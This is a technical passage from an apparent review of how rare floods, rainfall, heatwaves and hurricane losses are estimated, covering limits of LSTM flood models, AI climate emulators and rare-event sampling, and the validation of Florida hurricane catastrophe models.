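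The results are compatible because return periods are local, whereas a jointly trained network has one ceiling for all its rivers. A flow of 40 mm a day might be a once-in-a-century flood in a dry catchment and an ordinary one in a wet catchment. If that flow is withheld from the dry catchment's data, the training set still includes many flows of the same size from other catchments, so the network can probably predict it by translocation without reaching the ceiling. The ceiling matters in the wettest places. In the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better on the rarest floods, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that seven of the ten catchments with the highest errors had floods above the LSTM's ceiling.

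Operators would normally train on all the floods they have data for, which raises the network's maximum output. But the Swiss networks were trained on every flood in their ten-year period and still could not reproduce the largest.

### Straight lines, constants and stated assumptions

Other models fail differently outside their training data. Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. A function built from these units is made of straight pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that these networks quickly become linear in any direction away from the origin.

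Suppose a ReLU network has learned y = x² from data between 0 and 10, approximating the curve with one straight piece per unit of x. The last piece, from 9 to 10, has a slope of 19. If the network extends this piece to x = 20, it predicts 100 + 10 × 19 = 290, while the true value is 400. Such a network has no maximum output, but it extrapolates correctly only if the true relation is also straight.

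A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups cases using thresholds, such as whether more than 80 mm of rain fell, and predicts the average flow of the training cases in the same group. If 80 mm is the highest rainfall threshold in any tree, the forest predicts the same flow for 100 mm as for 1,000 mm, other things being equal. Its prediction can never exceed the largest flow in the training data.

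An LSTM, a ReLU network and a random forest could thus fit the same record equally well and give very different predictions outside its range. We cannot tell from the record which prediction is right, so any extrapolation rests on an assumption, which in these models is implicit in the design.

Statisticians can state their assumption about extrapolation openly, as Buriticá and Engelke do in *Progression* (2024). Their method puts the input and the outcome on a common scale based on how rare each value is. It assumes that their relation takes a simple form near the edge of the data and keeps that form beyond it. If the assumption holds, the error outside the data has a mathematical bound. One version uses a random forest where data are plentiful and moves smoothly to the extrapolation rule at the edge.

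As a simplified example, suppose that near the edge of the data, each tenfold increase in the return period of rainfall multiplies the return period of the resulting flood by six. If rain with a 100-year return period typically causes a 40-year flood, then 1,000-year rain should cause a 240-year flood. To convert that return period into millimetres of flow, a hydrologist still has to estimate the tail of the flow distribution, including its uncertain shape parameter.

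The assumption fails if the relation changes outside the recorded range, for example when the soil can absorb no more water or a river overtops its banks. The method is also designed for one input, or for several whose separate effects add up. Floods often depend on combinations of inputs, because the same rain does more damage on saturated soil or melting snow. Baste and colleagues cite research in which only 18–44% of extreme annual floods coincided with the heaviest rainfall.

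### Models without a ceiling

Frame and colleagues also tested a version of the LSTM that conserves water. It tracks rain in millimetres and has no tanh between its memory and its output, so its predictions can keep growing with the rain. It was less accurate than the ordinary LSTM on extreme floods, although they had expected this design to help with unprecedented storms.

HBV and the hybrid also underestimated the largest floods in the US test. For floods with return periods above 50 years, the typical error was close to 60% for all three models. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found two likely causes in individual floods. In some, enough rain fell to account for the flood, but HBV has no fast route for water to reach the river, so its stores released the water too slowly. In others, more water flowed down the river than the recorded rainfall could supply. Missing snowmelt may explain part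 of the difference. If the rainfall data are too low, a model that conserves water cannot make up the shortfall, though an LSTM can learn to correct the error if it is systematic.

A fast route for runoff seems to help. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, built an hourly hybrid model in which rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it runs off over the surface. Adding this process barely changed the overall scores but reduced the errors in flood peaks of every return period. For floods with return periods of 100 years or more, the hybrid's peak error was 34% lower than that of an hourly LSTM, though the two models used different weather data, which may account for some of the gap.

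Hybrids also look more robust to a changing climate. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on 1960–1990 data from 918 catchments in Central Europe and tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023. They measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average flow. The LSTM's median score fell by 0.04–0.05 in the warmer period and the hybrid's by at most 0.03. But the LSTM was still the most accurate of the models, so the choice may depend on whether a user cares about accuracy today or is planning for a much warmer climate.

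A model can score well on this measure even if it handles water unrealistically. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with a hidden 15% water loss, and it still scored 0.93, compared with 0.97 for one that loses none. *HydroTuring* therefore tests models on artificial weather, changing one input at a time and checking whether the response obeys physical laws. An LSTM already trained for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. But AI models passed 74% of their tests overall and process-based models passed 76%, so basing a model on physical processes does not guarantee that it behaves realistically.

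An engineer designing a dam can start with a quick check by calculating the LSTM's maximum output. If that maximum is below the flood the dam must withstand, the network is unsuitable. Removing the limit allows a large enough output, but its accuracy depends on the rainfall data and on how well the model represents how rain reaches the river.

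## Climate emulators used to estimate how often unseen events occur

Dam designers need to know how a river responds to extreme rain and how often such rain falls. A single storm can change the estimated frequency. When NOAA revised its rainfall estimates for Texas in 2018 to include Hurricane Harvey, the 24-hour rainfall with a 100-year return period rose by more than 3 inches (76 mm) around Houston, according to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*.

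Emulators seem to get around the problem of short records. Once trained, they need so little computing that researchers can simulate thousands of years of weather and count the extremes. An early example, *LUCIE* (Guan, 2024), took 2.4 hours to train on one graphics processor and then ran stably for 100 simulated years with 100 ensemble members.

### Ten thousand years of simulated weather

In their 2024 report on rainfall estimates for dams, the National Academies proposed designing for an amount of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in a year, estimated from very large sets of simulations, instead of the "maximum possible" rainfall. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, tried this with ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI trained on ERA5. They started 12 runs from different days and gave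 each the sea temperatures and other outside conditions of 2001–2022, repeated 40 times. This produced 10,560 years of simulated weather, and each 880-year run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

As more years were simulated, the highest daily rainfall and temperature in most US grid cells exceeded the highest values in 83 years of ERA5. Paciorek and Cooley fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 499 most extreme days in each cell. The fitted 1,000-year and 10,000-year rainfall agreed closely with a direct count of the simulated days, whereas the more common fit to annual maxima gave values much too high in the wettest places. The standard error was generally below 15% of the estimate, even for return periods of 100,000 years.

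That precision applies to ACE2's weather, which may differ from the real weather. Let p be the real yearly probability of an event and q its probability in the emulator. If we count the event in N independent simulated years, the expected squared error is

$$(q-p)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{N}.$$

Simulating more years reduces sampling error but not the emulator's bias. Suppose an event happens on average once in 1,000 years in reality but once in 2,000 years in the emulator. With 10,560 simulated years, the standard error of the event count is about 44% of its expected value. Simulating a hundred times as many years reduces this to 4.4%, but the estimated return period approaches 2,000 years, twice the true value.

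ACE2's rainfall tail may be lighter than the real one. The shape parameter ξ was negative in 56% of the cells, which implies an upper limit on rainfall, while earlier studies mostly found positive values. Paciorek and Cooley's estimates of ξ fell as they raised the threshold, so the earlier estimates may have been too high because short records require low thresholds. Paciorek and Cooley leave open whether ACE2's tail is also too light. Their simulation also replays one 22-year history of the oceans 480 times, so it contains no weather that depends on a sea-temperature pattern absent from those years.

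### Evidence about the learned tail

An emulator can simulate record-breaking events and still misjudge how often they occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, showed this with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that runs fast enough to simulate one summer 50,000 times. They trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim's output and ran it 50,000 times too. It produced heatwaves much hotter than any in its training data, but its return periods were wrong even for events that recur every few decades. For France, its estimate happened to match PlaSim's at a return period of about 2,000 years, so a check at that point alone would have made the emulator look accurate.

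No such truth exists for emulators trained on ERA5, but they can be compared with physics-based models. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of each kind over 1979–2014. Monthly temperatures over land varied less between runs of the same AI model than between runs of the same physics-based model, with variances of 2.37 K² and 2.84 K² respectively. Two other AI models, excluded from the main comparison, had a variance of only 0.91 K².

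The AI models' extremes were also milder, and the gap was widest at the most extreme levels. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months was more than 1 K higher in the physics-based models, mainly because the AI models had a weaker seasonal cycle. Compared with ERA5, the AI models' range was too narrow, but the physics-based models' range was too wide by a larger margin. These results are for monthly averages, so they provide little evidence about single-day downpours.

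### Steering a physics model towards extremes

AI+RES, a method from Lancelin and colleagues, can use an emulator that misestimates how often events occur, because the emulator only picks out promising simulations. The physics-based model produces all the weather used in the estimate. The target is the average temperature over a region during the first week of August.

1. Start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July from almost identical states and let them drift apart for 20 days.
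2. Pause on 22 July, 27 July and 1 August. From the current state of each run, make 100 emulator forecasts of the target week. Their average is the run's score.
3. Clone runs with high scores and discard runs with low ones, keeping the total at 400. Disturb the surface pressure slightly so that the clones diverge.
4. Give each run a weight that cancels the effect of the cloning. After the target week, use the weights of all runs above a given temperature to estimate the probability of exceeding it.

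If a run scores s standard deviations above the average, then at the first selection

$$\text{expected copies}\propto e^{1.6s},\qquad \text{weight of each copy}\propto e^{-1.6s}.$$

A run one standard deviation above the average therefore gets about five times as many copies as an average run, and each copy counts a fifth as much. The later selections use 1.8 and 2.0 instead of 1.6 and allow for the cloning already done.

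Because of the weights, a poor emulator makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them on average. A single estimate can still be badly misleading. When Lancelin and colleagues used the current temperature as the score, which poorly predicts a heatwave ten days later, the estimated temperatures levelled off at return periods beyond about 100 years, falsely suggesting that heatwaves had reached their upper limit.

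With the emulator's scores, 400 runs gave accurate results for France and the US Midwest up to return periods of 50,000 years, the limit of the 50,000 reference simulations. The same number of ordinary runs was accurate only up to about 50 years. Extreme value fits to 400 ordinary runs were consistent with the truth, but at 10,000 years their uncertainty was up to four times as large.

For 10,000-year heatwaves, direct simulation would have needed more than 100 times as many runs to produce as many examples. The gain in the precision of the estimated probability also exceeded 100 for the Midwest, but for France it peaked at 25 and then fell to 10. The emulator has no information on soil moisture, which probably matters more for heatwaves in France than in the Midwest.

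These gains don't count the computing time for the emulator's forecasts. By a rough count, the method needs 100 days of emulated weather for every day simulated by PlaSim, and the emulator was only about ten times faster than PlaSim, on different hardware. In this test, the forecasts probably took more computing time than the simulations they guided. The method should save computing time with full climate models, because emulators can be up to 10,000 times faster than conventional weather models.

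The return periods also apply only to the single state from which every run started on 2 July. For France, the team chose the state that had led to the hottest target week in the training data. A 10,000-year heatwave here is one that happens once in 10,000 replays of that summer. Starting the runs in spring would remove this restriction. Lancelin and colleagues did not address whether PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones.

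### Storms generated on request

The rainfall generator StormGen produces possible continuations of a storm from its opening hours, rather than simulating whole years. Its developers withheld Hurricane Harvey and other extreme storms from its training. For each withheld storm, the model received the opening hours and a description of an extreme storm type that the developers had defined from the training data, but not the storm's own duration or intensity.

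For Harvey, the developers supplied one hour of rain from around landfall. The 64 continuations lasted between 32 and 96 hours, a range that includes the 71 hours in the available record, and their rain came in repeated bursts, as Harvey's did. But they produced too much rain. In two Houston watersheds, the median rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one continuation in ten exceeded about 460 mm.

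StormGen can generate plausible storms like these, but its output alone does not show how often they occur. Because the request specified an extreme storm, the share of extremes in the output partly reflects the request. Calculating a return period also requires the rate of storms that fit both the opening and the requested type, which has to come from another source. Suppose that half of the continuations from some opening exceed 300 mm. The return period of such rain is 100 years if matching storms occur once in 50 years, but 1,000 years if they occur once in 500 years.

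StormGen's developers accept this. They say that generated storms should count as scenarios, not years of record, and that the storms' frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return periods. In a test that withheld no extremes, StormGen's catalogue contained close matches for 45% of the most severe 2% of reference storms. An equally large catalogue of observed storms matched 33%, but the uncertainties overlap. The developers also report that a larger catalogue covers more kinds of flood, but that experiment used altered versions of historical rainfall in place of StormGen's storms, so it isn't evidence about StormGen itself.

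### Finding a disaster by gradient descent

Researchers can also choose the disaster first and search for weather that leads to it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did this with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in September 2022. They looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have sent Fiona into the US East Coast, as happened with Sandy in 2012.

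They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the processes its grid cannot resolve. Backpropagation, which Sun and colleagues used to trace GraphCast's Dubai forecast to its inputs, can show how each value in NeuralGCM's starting state affects the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal defined a quantity to minimise:

$$J=(\text{forecast}-\text{target})^2+\alpha\,(\text{mean squared change to the start})+\text{noise penalty}$$

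The forecast is a measure of pressure near Sandy's landfall, the target is an extremely low value, and α sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. In each of 1,000 steps, the algorithm adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce J.

The altered Fiona turned west and reached 919 hPa at the chosen point, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The unaltered forecast had a 976 hPa storm near Nova Scotia. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane. The same settings turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms of 922–936 hPa.

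Hakim and Agrawal checked whether the result was plausible. Two versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids, started from the same altered state, gave 927 and 929 hPa. The air in the trough, about 5.5 km up, cooled to −22 °C. Weather balloons at two sites in Virginia had recorded lows of −21 and −20 °C for that date and hour since the early 1960s, so the trough was at the edge of what has been observed. The grid used for the search is a bigger weakness, because its cells are about 300 km wide and cannot resolve a hurricane's core. The unaltered forecast put Fiona at 985–990 hPa for most of the two days, while the real storm was at 930–935 hPa.

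The search does not give a probability because it returns only one starting state. The probability of such a storm depends on how many starting states lead to it and how likely each is. Even the storm's strength depends on the arbitrary choice of α. Multiplying α by ten gives 950 hPa, and setting it to zero gives 896 hPa.

The team also made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none came close to the altered Fiona. The chance of such a storm under these random changes could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or millions of times smaller. Emergency planners can still use the storm in an exercise, but insurers could not use it to price cover because their models need a yearly rate for every storm in their event sets.

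### Climates outside the training data

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups. The protocol called for training on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and testing on 2015–2024, with observed sea temperatures as input. The groups then repeated the simulations with sea temperatures raised everywhere by 2 K or 4 K. No observations exist for those cases, but physics-based models consistently predict that land will warm more than the sea.

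Over the historical period, most of the AI models matched ERA5's average climate better than the physics-based model used for comparison. Their results diverged when the seas were made warmer. NeuralGCM and the purely learned DLESyM came fairly close to the physics-based result. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen warmed, but no more over land than over sea. cBottle, MD-1.5 and a version of ACE2 produced implausible cooling over land.

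The three models that simulated cooler land had also underestimated the warming of 2015–2024, the test decade withheld from training, so their test results were some sign that they would fail. The two ArchesWeather models showed no such sign, having followed the recent warming well. Disagreement between models may also be a warning sign. Landsberg and colleagues found that the variance in average land temperature between their five AI models was 0.73 K² in the training period, 0.69 K² in the test decade and 1.42 K² with seas 2 K warmer.

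Part of the difficulty is that the historical record contains only one path of warming. The comparison excluded carbon dioxide as an input because it rises steadily, so a network can use its level to infer the date and learn when past events such as El Niños occurred. But Henn and colleagues think ACE2 missed the warming trend because of this exclusion, since a similar version with carbon dioxide had captured it.

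Training emulators on physics-based simulations avoids relying on the single historical record. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments with ACE2. One version, trained on simulated climates with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide, interpolated between them to reproduce an unseen climate with three times today's level. It matched the frequency of extreme daily rain better than a coarser version of the physics-based model it imitated.

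When the researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the same emulator's atmosphere warmed to its final state within about 90 days. The ocean should have slowed the warming much more, and its speed violated the conservation of energy. Another version, trained on simulations of the historical period, warmed too little when the seas warmed as observed but carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. In the training data of both versions, warm seas had always come with high carbon dioxide, so the networks had not learned to separate their effects. Adding simulations that combined sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels at random largely fixed this.

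Beucler and colleagues point out that such tests measure only how closely an emulator follows its reference model. Physics-based models give different estimates of how much the Earth will warm, and an emulator trained on one of them learns that model's estimate.

### What each check can establish

Lancelin and colleagues used the most direct check on a frequency estimate. They trained their emulator on a short part of a physics-based simulation and compared its return periods with those from a much longer simulation. Developers could do the same for ACE2, using a training period as long as the real record. If an emulator recovered the right frequencies from several physics-based models that produce extremes at different rates, it would be more credible when trained on the real atmosphere. The obstacle is computing time, because only simplified models like PlaSim can easily simulate tens of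 thousands of years.

Withholding extremes from training, as in the StormGen and FourCastNet experiments, tests whether a model can produce an unseen event at all. It is a poor test of whether the model produces such events at the right frequency, because removing the extremes also changes the frequencies in the training data. A generator that reproduced StormGen's restricted training set perfectly would never produce a storm beyond the boundary.

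Checks of physical consistency don't require a long simulation or a withheld event, but their results can be hard to interpret. In real weather, tiny disturbances grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that accurate AI weather models lack this effect. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards with useful skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. They attribute both results to training data that leave out small, fast processes.

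A more realistic model can also make worse forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, small disturbances grew more like they do in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Nobody has yet shown how much a missing butterfly effect matters for estimates of how often extremes occur. It is still a reason to run the clones in a physics-based model, as AI+RES does, because clones that differ only slightly would separate too slowly in an emulator.

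Forecast scores are a poor basis for choosing an emulator to estimate how often extreme events occur. Beucler and colleagues report that the version of ACE2 with the lowest short-range error did not necessarily have the most accurate long-run climate, and they suggest selecting versions by their long-run statistics. For an emulator trained on ERA5, those statistics can be checked against only a few decades of weather, which is too short a record to show whether its estimate of a 1,000-year storm is right.

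## How hurricane catastrophe models estimate and check rare losses

Insurers have to price next year's policies even if nobody knows how often a 1,000-year storm occurs. For hurricanes, they use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the distribution of financial losses. These models have helped set prices and reserves for about thirty years, so regulators and insurers have had time to develop ways to check estimates of losses too rare to observe.

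### Hurricane Andrew and the limits of past claims

Until the early 1990s, most insurers priced hurricane cover from their own past claims, averaged over a few decades. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami and caused about $15 billion in insured losses, and several insurers failed. Developers had filled South Florida's coast with houses during decades with few hurricanes, so the claims record contained neither a comparable storm nor most of the property in Andrew's path.

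A few companies had sold simulation models since the late 1980s, and the industry adopted them widely after Hurricane Andrew. In 1995 Florida's legislature set up a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to judge them. The Commission's latest rules are in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). An insurer that applies for new home-insurance rates in Florida must use methods the Commission has accepted, without modifying them.

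Hurricane losses vary so much from year to year that even a long claims record gives a poor estimate of the average annual loss. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives model results for the Association's portfolio of coastal property. In one of the models, RMS RiskLink from Moody's, the average annual loss is $413 million and the standard deviation is $1,585 million. An average over 30 independent years would have a standard error of 1,585/√30, or $289 million, which is 70% of the average annual loss.

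Fitting a curve to past losses helps only if the curve has the right tail. *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) tests several curves on US hurricane damage, adjusted to recent economic conditions, by fitting them to losses from 1900–1999 and comparing the predictions with later storms. Every method estimated the probability of damage above $50 billion well. For $100 billion and more, the lognormal and log-logistic curves and a simple count of past losses all gave probabilities that were too low, while the log-Cauchy curve tended to overestimate the most extreme losses. The log-Gumbel curve was among the best. It put the probability of exceeding $100 billion at 0.159, give or take 0.055, and the actual figure was 0.182. But the test identified the good curves using later storms, data that an insurer choosing a curve in 1999 did not have.

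### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model estimates losses through a chain of calculations instead of relying on the record of past claims. *Using Generative Models to Produce Realistic Populations of the United Kingdom Windstorms* (2024) divides the chain into four modules: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and finance.

The hazard module creates the storms. Modellers fit probability distributions to features of past hurricanes, such as where they came ashore, their central pressure, their forward speed and the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. They draw thousands of new storms from these distributions. For each storm, a formula gives the wind speed at every distance and direction from the centre, and the model reduces the wind speed over rough ground such as forests and suburbs. A surge model uses the same storm to calculate the depth of seawater at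 each building. Florida's hurricane standards cover wind damage only, and the Commission reviews flood and surge models separately.

The exposure module lists the insured buildings, with their location, construction, age and value. The vulnerability module converts the wind speed at each building into a damage ratio, the cost of repair as a share of the building's value. The financial module applies deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance. It may also add demand surge, the rise in labour and material prices after a large disaster, when thousands of owners need repairs at once.

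The financial module needs the full distribution of damage because using only the average can give the wrong insurer payout. Suppose houses with a $6,000 deductible suffer an average of $6,000 of damage at a certain wind speed. Subtracting the deductible from the average gives a payout of zero. But if half the houses are undamaged and the other half each suffer $12,000 of damage, the insurer pays $6,000 on each damaged house, or an average of $3,000 across all the houses.

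### The exceedance probability curve

Running every simulated storm through the chain produces an event loss table, which lists each storm's loss and its yearly rate. Here is an invented table with only three storms.

| Storm | Loss | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | 0.010 |
| B | $10 billion | 0.004 |
| C | $20 billion | 0.001 |

If storms occur independently, the chance that at least one storm in a year causes a loss of x or more is

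$$1-\exp\Big(-\sum_{i:\,L_i\ge x}\lambda_i\Big),$$

where L is the loss from a storm and λ its rate. Storms B and C both reach $10 billion, and their rates add up to 0.005. The chance of such a loss is therefore 0.5% a year, which makes $10 billion the 200-year loss. Repeating the calculation for every x gives the exceedance probability curve. Multiplying each loss by its rate and adding up the results gives the average annual loss, here $110 million.

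This curve describes the largest single loss in a year. Insurers also need a curve for the year's total loss, because two moderate hurricanes can cost as much as one severe one. Most modellers estimate it by simulating many years and ranking them by total loss. In *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses*, Gollini and Rougier (2015) compared six ways of estimating the tail of this second curve from a large event loss table for US hurricanes.

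### Precision and accuracy

STORM, a public set of simulated hurricanes mentioned in *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026), covers 10,000 years. In a simulation of that length, the 200-year loss is about the 50th largest (10,000 / 200). If the modellers ran the simulation again with new random numbers, the number of years above that loss would typically change by about √50, or 7. A count of 57 would mean a return period of 175 years, and a count of 43 would mean 233. Simulating 100,000 years would narrow the range to 191–209 years.

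An observed record of 150 years contains, on average, 0.75 years with a 1-in-200-year loss, and there is a 47% chance that it contains none. If it contains exactly one, the 95% interval for the true return period runs from 27 years to about 5,900. The modellers fitted their storm distributions to a record of roughly this length. Simulating more years adds no observations to that record and only estimates more precisely what the model implies, as with the thousands of years of weather simulated by the emulator ACE2.

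*Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) describes a bond that would pay out after severe windstorms in Germany. The bond's designers simulated two million years to estimate the losses, but they had 22 years of observations, only 12 of which contained a qualifying loss. They note that their confidence bounds hold "if the chosen model is the right one".

Florida's rules treat the two kinds of error separately. The Commission requires enough simulation to bring the standard error of the average loss below 2.5% in every county. With losses as variable as those of the Texas portfolio, that would take about 24,000 simulated years under simple random sampling. The Commission counts a model as accurate if it meets the standards, but adds that this cannot necessarily mean that the model "conforms exactly to known facts". Whether a model is accepted therefore depends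 on how much error the checks can detect.

### Checking how often storms occur

Modellers must show that their simulated hurricanes make landfall about as often as real ones. The Commission supplies a reference set covering 125 years, in which 75 hurricanes made landfall in Florida, including 26 in Category 1 and three in Category 5. A count of 26 is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, so the comparison can detect a model that produces far too many or too few Category 1 hurricanes. It is a much weaker check on Category 5 hurricanes, because three landfalls in 125 years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average interval anywhere from 14 to 200 years.

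The record is thinner still for a single stretch of coast. In northeast Florida, the reference set has three landfalls, none above Category 2. That is compatible with a major hurricane every 42 years or with none for millennia. The Commission does not allow a model to give any Florida postcode a zero loss, so modellers have to estimate rates for storms missing from the record, usually by smoothing the rates along neighbouring coasts. This resembles the storm transposition that dam engineers use, and it needs the same judgement about which places are alike.

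Modellers also compare the number of landfalls per year. If hurricanes arrived independently at the observed average of 0.6 a year, about 69 of the 125 years would have none, 41 would have one and 15 would have two or more. The actual numbers are 74, 31 and 20. Hurricanes may therefore cluster, which would make very expensive years more likely than in the three-storm calculation above, but 125 years are too few to be sure.

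All these comparisons assume that the past century is a fair guide to next year. Vendors may adjust their storm rates for climate change, but they must then submit results with and without the adjustment.

Geological evidence can extend the record. A large surge can wash sand over a beach into the lake or marsh behind it, leaving a layer that geologists can date. Some sites preserve several thousand years of these layers. They can show that a model underestimates how often the greatest surges occur, much as the traces near Cairns supported Lin and Emanuel's simulations over a curve fitted to the historical storms. But weak storms leave no layer, and the thickness of the sand does not reliably indicate wind speed. A beach may also have been lower, and so easier to overtop, when the older layers formed.

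### Checking winds, damage and whole storms

A single well-observed hurricane can test the wind module because its winds hit thousands of sites. The Commission's reviewers compare modelled with observed winds for Charley (2004), Wilma (2005), Irma (2017) and Michael (2018), a deliberately varied group. This comparison can reveal whether modelled winds fade too slowly inland or too quickly away from the centre, but not whether such storms are common. It is weakest near the centre of the most violent storms, where instruments often fail.

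To estimate damage, modellers combine insurance claims with engineering analysis, laboratory tests and inspections after storms. Claims can show that a damage curve is too steep or too gentle at wind speeds that many houses have experienced. But few claims come from the most extreme winds, and houses built to recent codes may never have faced such winds. Because claims also depend on more than the wind, reviewers examine how the modellers accounted for lawsuits, the point at which an insurer writes a house off, and damage that wind and flood caused together.

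The most direct check is to run the model on a real hurricane, using the buildings insured at the time, and compare the modelled loss with the claims. Florida requires such comparisons with data from more than two insurers, including the state-backed Citizens. The storms include Irma, Michael and Ian (2022), plus Helene and Milton (2024) where data exist. Moody's RMS (2023) reported that industry losses from its 2023 model were within 10% of actual losses for the hurricanes of 2016–2020.

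That is a good result for the wind and damage modules, though it comes from the vendor and has other limits. The modellers reconstructed each storm knowing its track and strength, so the result does not show how well anyone could have predicted the loss. Damage curves based on claims may also have been fitted partly to the same storms, in which case the replay partly tests the model on its own training data. Finally, a replay does not test the model's estimates of how often storms occur, so a model could reproduce the loss from every past hurricane perfectly and still estimate that a 50-year storm occurs only once in 500 years on average.

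Errors can also cancel in a replay. Suppose a model's winds are 10% too strong in Category 2 hurricanes, and its damage curve underestimates damage by just enough to compensate. Replays of Category 2 storms will match the claims. But if the model's winds are right in a Category 5 storm, it will understate a loss that could bankrupt an insurer. The Commission therefore requires each component to be sound by itself and forbids adjusting one to make up for a fault in another, though it can enforce this only if reviewers find the adjustment.

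Florida also compares the model's average annual loss with the average from historical storms. This is the only routine check that tests frequency and damage together, and it is weak. If Florida's losses were as variable as those in the Texas portfolio, a 125-year average would have a standard error of 34%. A model could then overestimate the average annual loss by 60% and still pass.

### Sensitivity tests and expert review

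Other checks don't need observed storms. The Commission lists relationships that must hold whatever the true risk is. Winds must fall as the ground gets rougher, and losses must not rise when a building gets stronger materials. Like the HydroTuring tests for river models, these checks can catch absurd behavior, but a model can pass all of them even if its storm rates are wrong by a factor of three.

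Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. The Commission requires vendors to vary the inputs together, because changing them one at a time hides interactions. Vendors that are new or have substantially changed their wind formula run a standard exercise. They test 100 combinations of inputs for each of three hurricane categories, using a track across southern Florida and an identical $100,000 house at each of 682 points on land.

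The exercise varies one input, the factor that converts wind speed well above the ground into wind speed at the surface, between 0.8 and 0.95. If damage rose with the fifth power of wind speed, a plausible round figure, raising the factor from 0.8 to 0.95 would multiply the loss by 2.4. Such an exercise shows where better measurements would help most, but not which value is right. It also cannot cover a process that the modellers left out, because that process has no input to vary.

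Expert review is meant to catch problems that numerical tests miss. Vendors treat much of their method as a trade secret, so a team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists inspects each model at the company. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) records five days of review for Verisk's model. Reviewers with access to the code and the confidential claims can find programming mistakes, undocumented changes and unjustified adjustments, but they are less likely to catch an assumption that the whole field shares.

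The team only verifies and reports. Under the rules, the Commission itself decides whether a model is appropriate. In November 2025, five of the Commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems.

Other insurers rely on this review too. The Texas association's *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2026) states that its staff have not directly verified the accuracy of their four models. To comply with the US actuarial standard on catastrophe modelling, they relied on documents from the vendors, including those submitted to Florida. A fault that Florida's reviewers miss could therefore also affect prices in Texas.

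### Four models of the same portfolio

Running several vendors' models on the same buildings roughly shows how much the modellers' choices matter. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association did this for about 293,000 structures insured in November 2025. The table gives the total annual loss from hurricanes and severe thunderstorms, excluding storm surge, in billions of dollars.

| Return period | Cotality | Impact Forecasting | RMS | Verisk | Highest ÷ lowest |
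|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.35 |
| 50 years | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.39 |
| 100 years | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 1.46 |
| 250 years | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 years | 14.6 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 1.53 |

When two models' loss estimates differ by 40 or 50%, their estimates of how often a given loss occurs differ by much more. Cotality's 500-year loss is $11.8 billion, while interpolating between Verisk's figures gives the same loss a return period of roughly 200 years. The counting error from simulating 10,000 years is small compared with this difference.

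The disagreement matters in practice because Texas law requires the Association to have funds for a 1-in-50-year season, and the four models' estimates of that season's losses range from $3.5 billion to $4.9 billion.

Updating a model can also change its estimates. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the value of insured property grew by 12%. Impact Forecasting kept the same version of its model, and its estimate of the 1,000-year loss rose by 9.5%. Cotality used a new version, and its estimate fell by 5.4%, leaving it about 14% lower than if it had also risen by 9.5%. There is no record of 1,000-year losses to check this change against.

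Comparing vendors' models can reveal an outlier, or an assumption that matters more than expected. It does not reveal errors the models share, and they have much in common because every vendor works from much the same hurricane record. According to the Association's own document, calibration against actual losses rests on "very sparse data". The spread between models is therefore better treated as a minimum for the uncertainty than as its full range.

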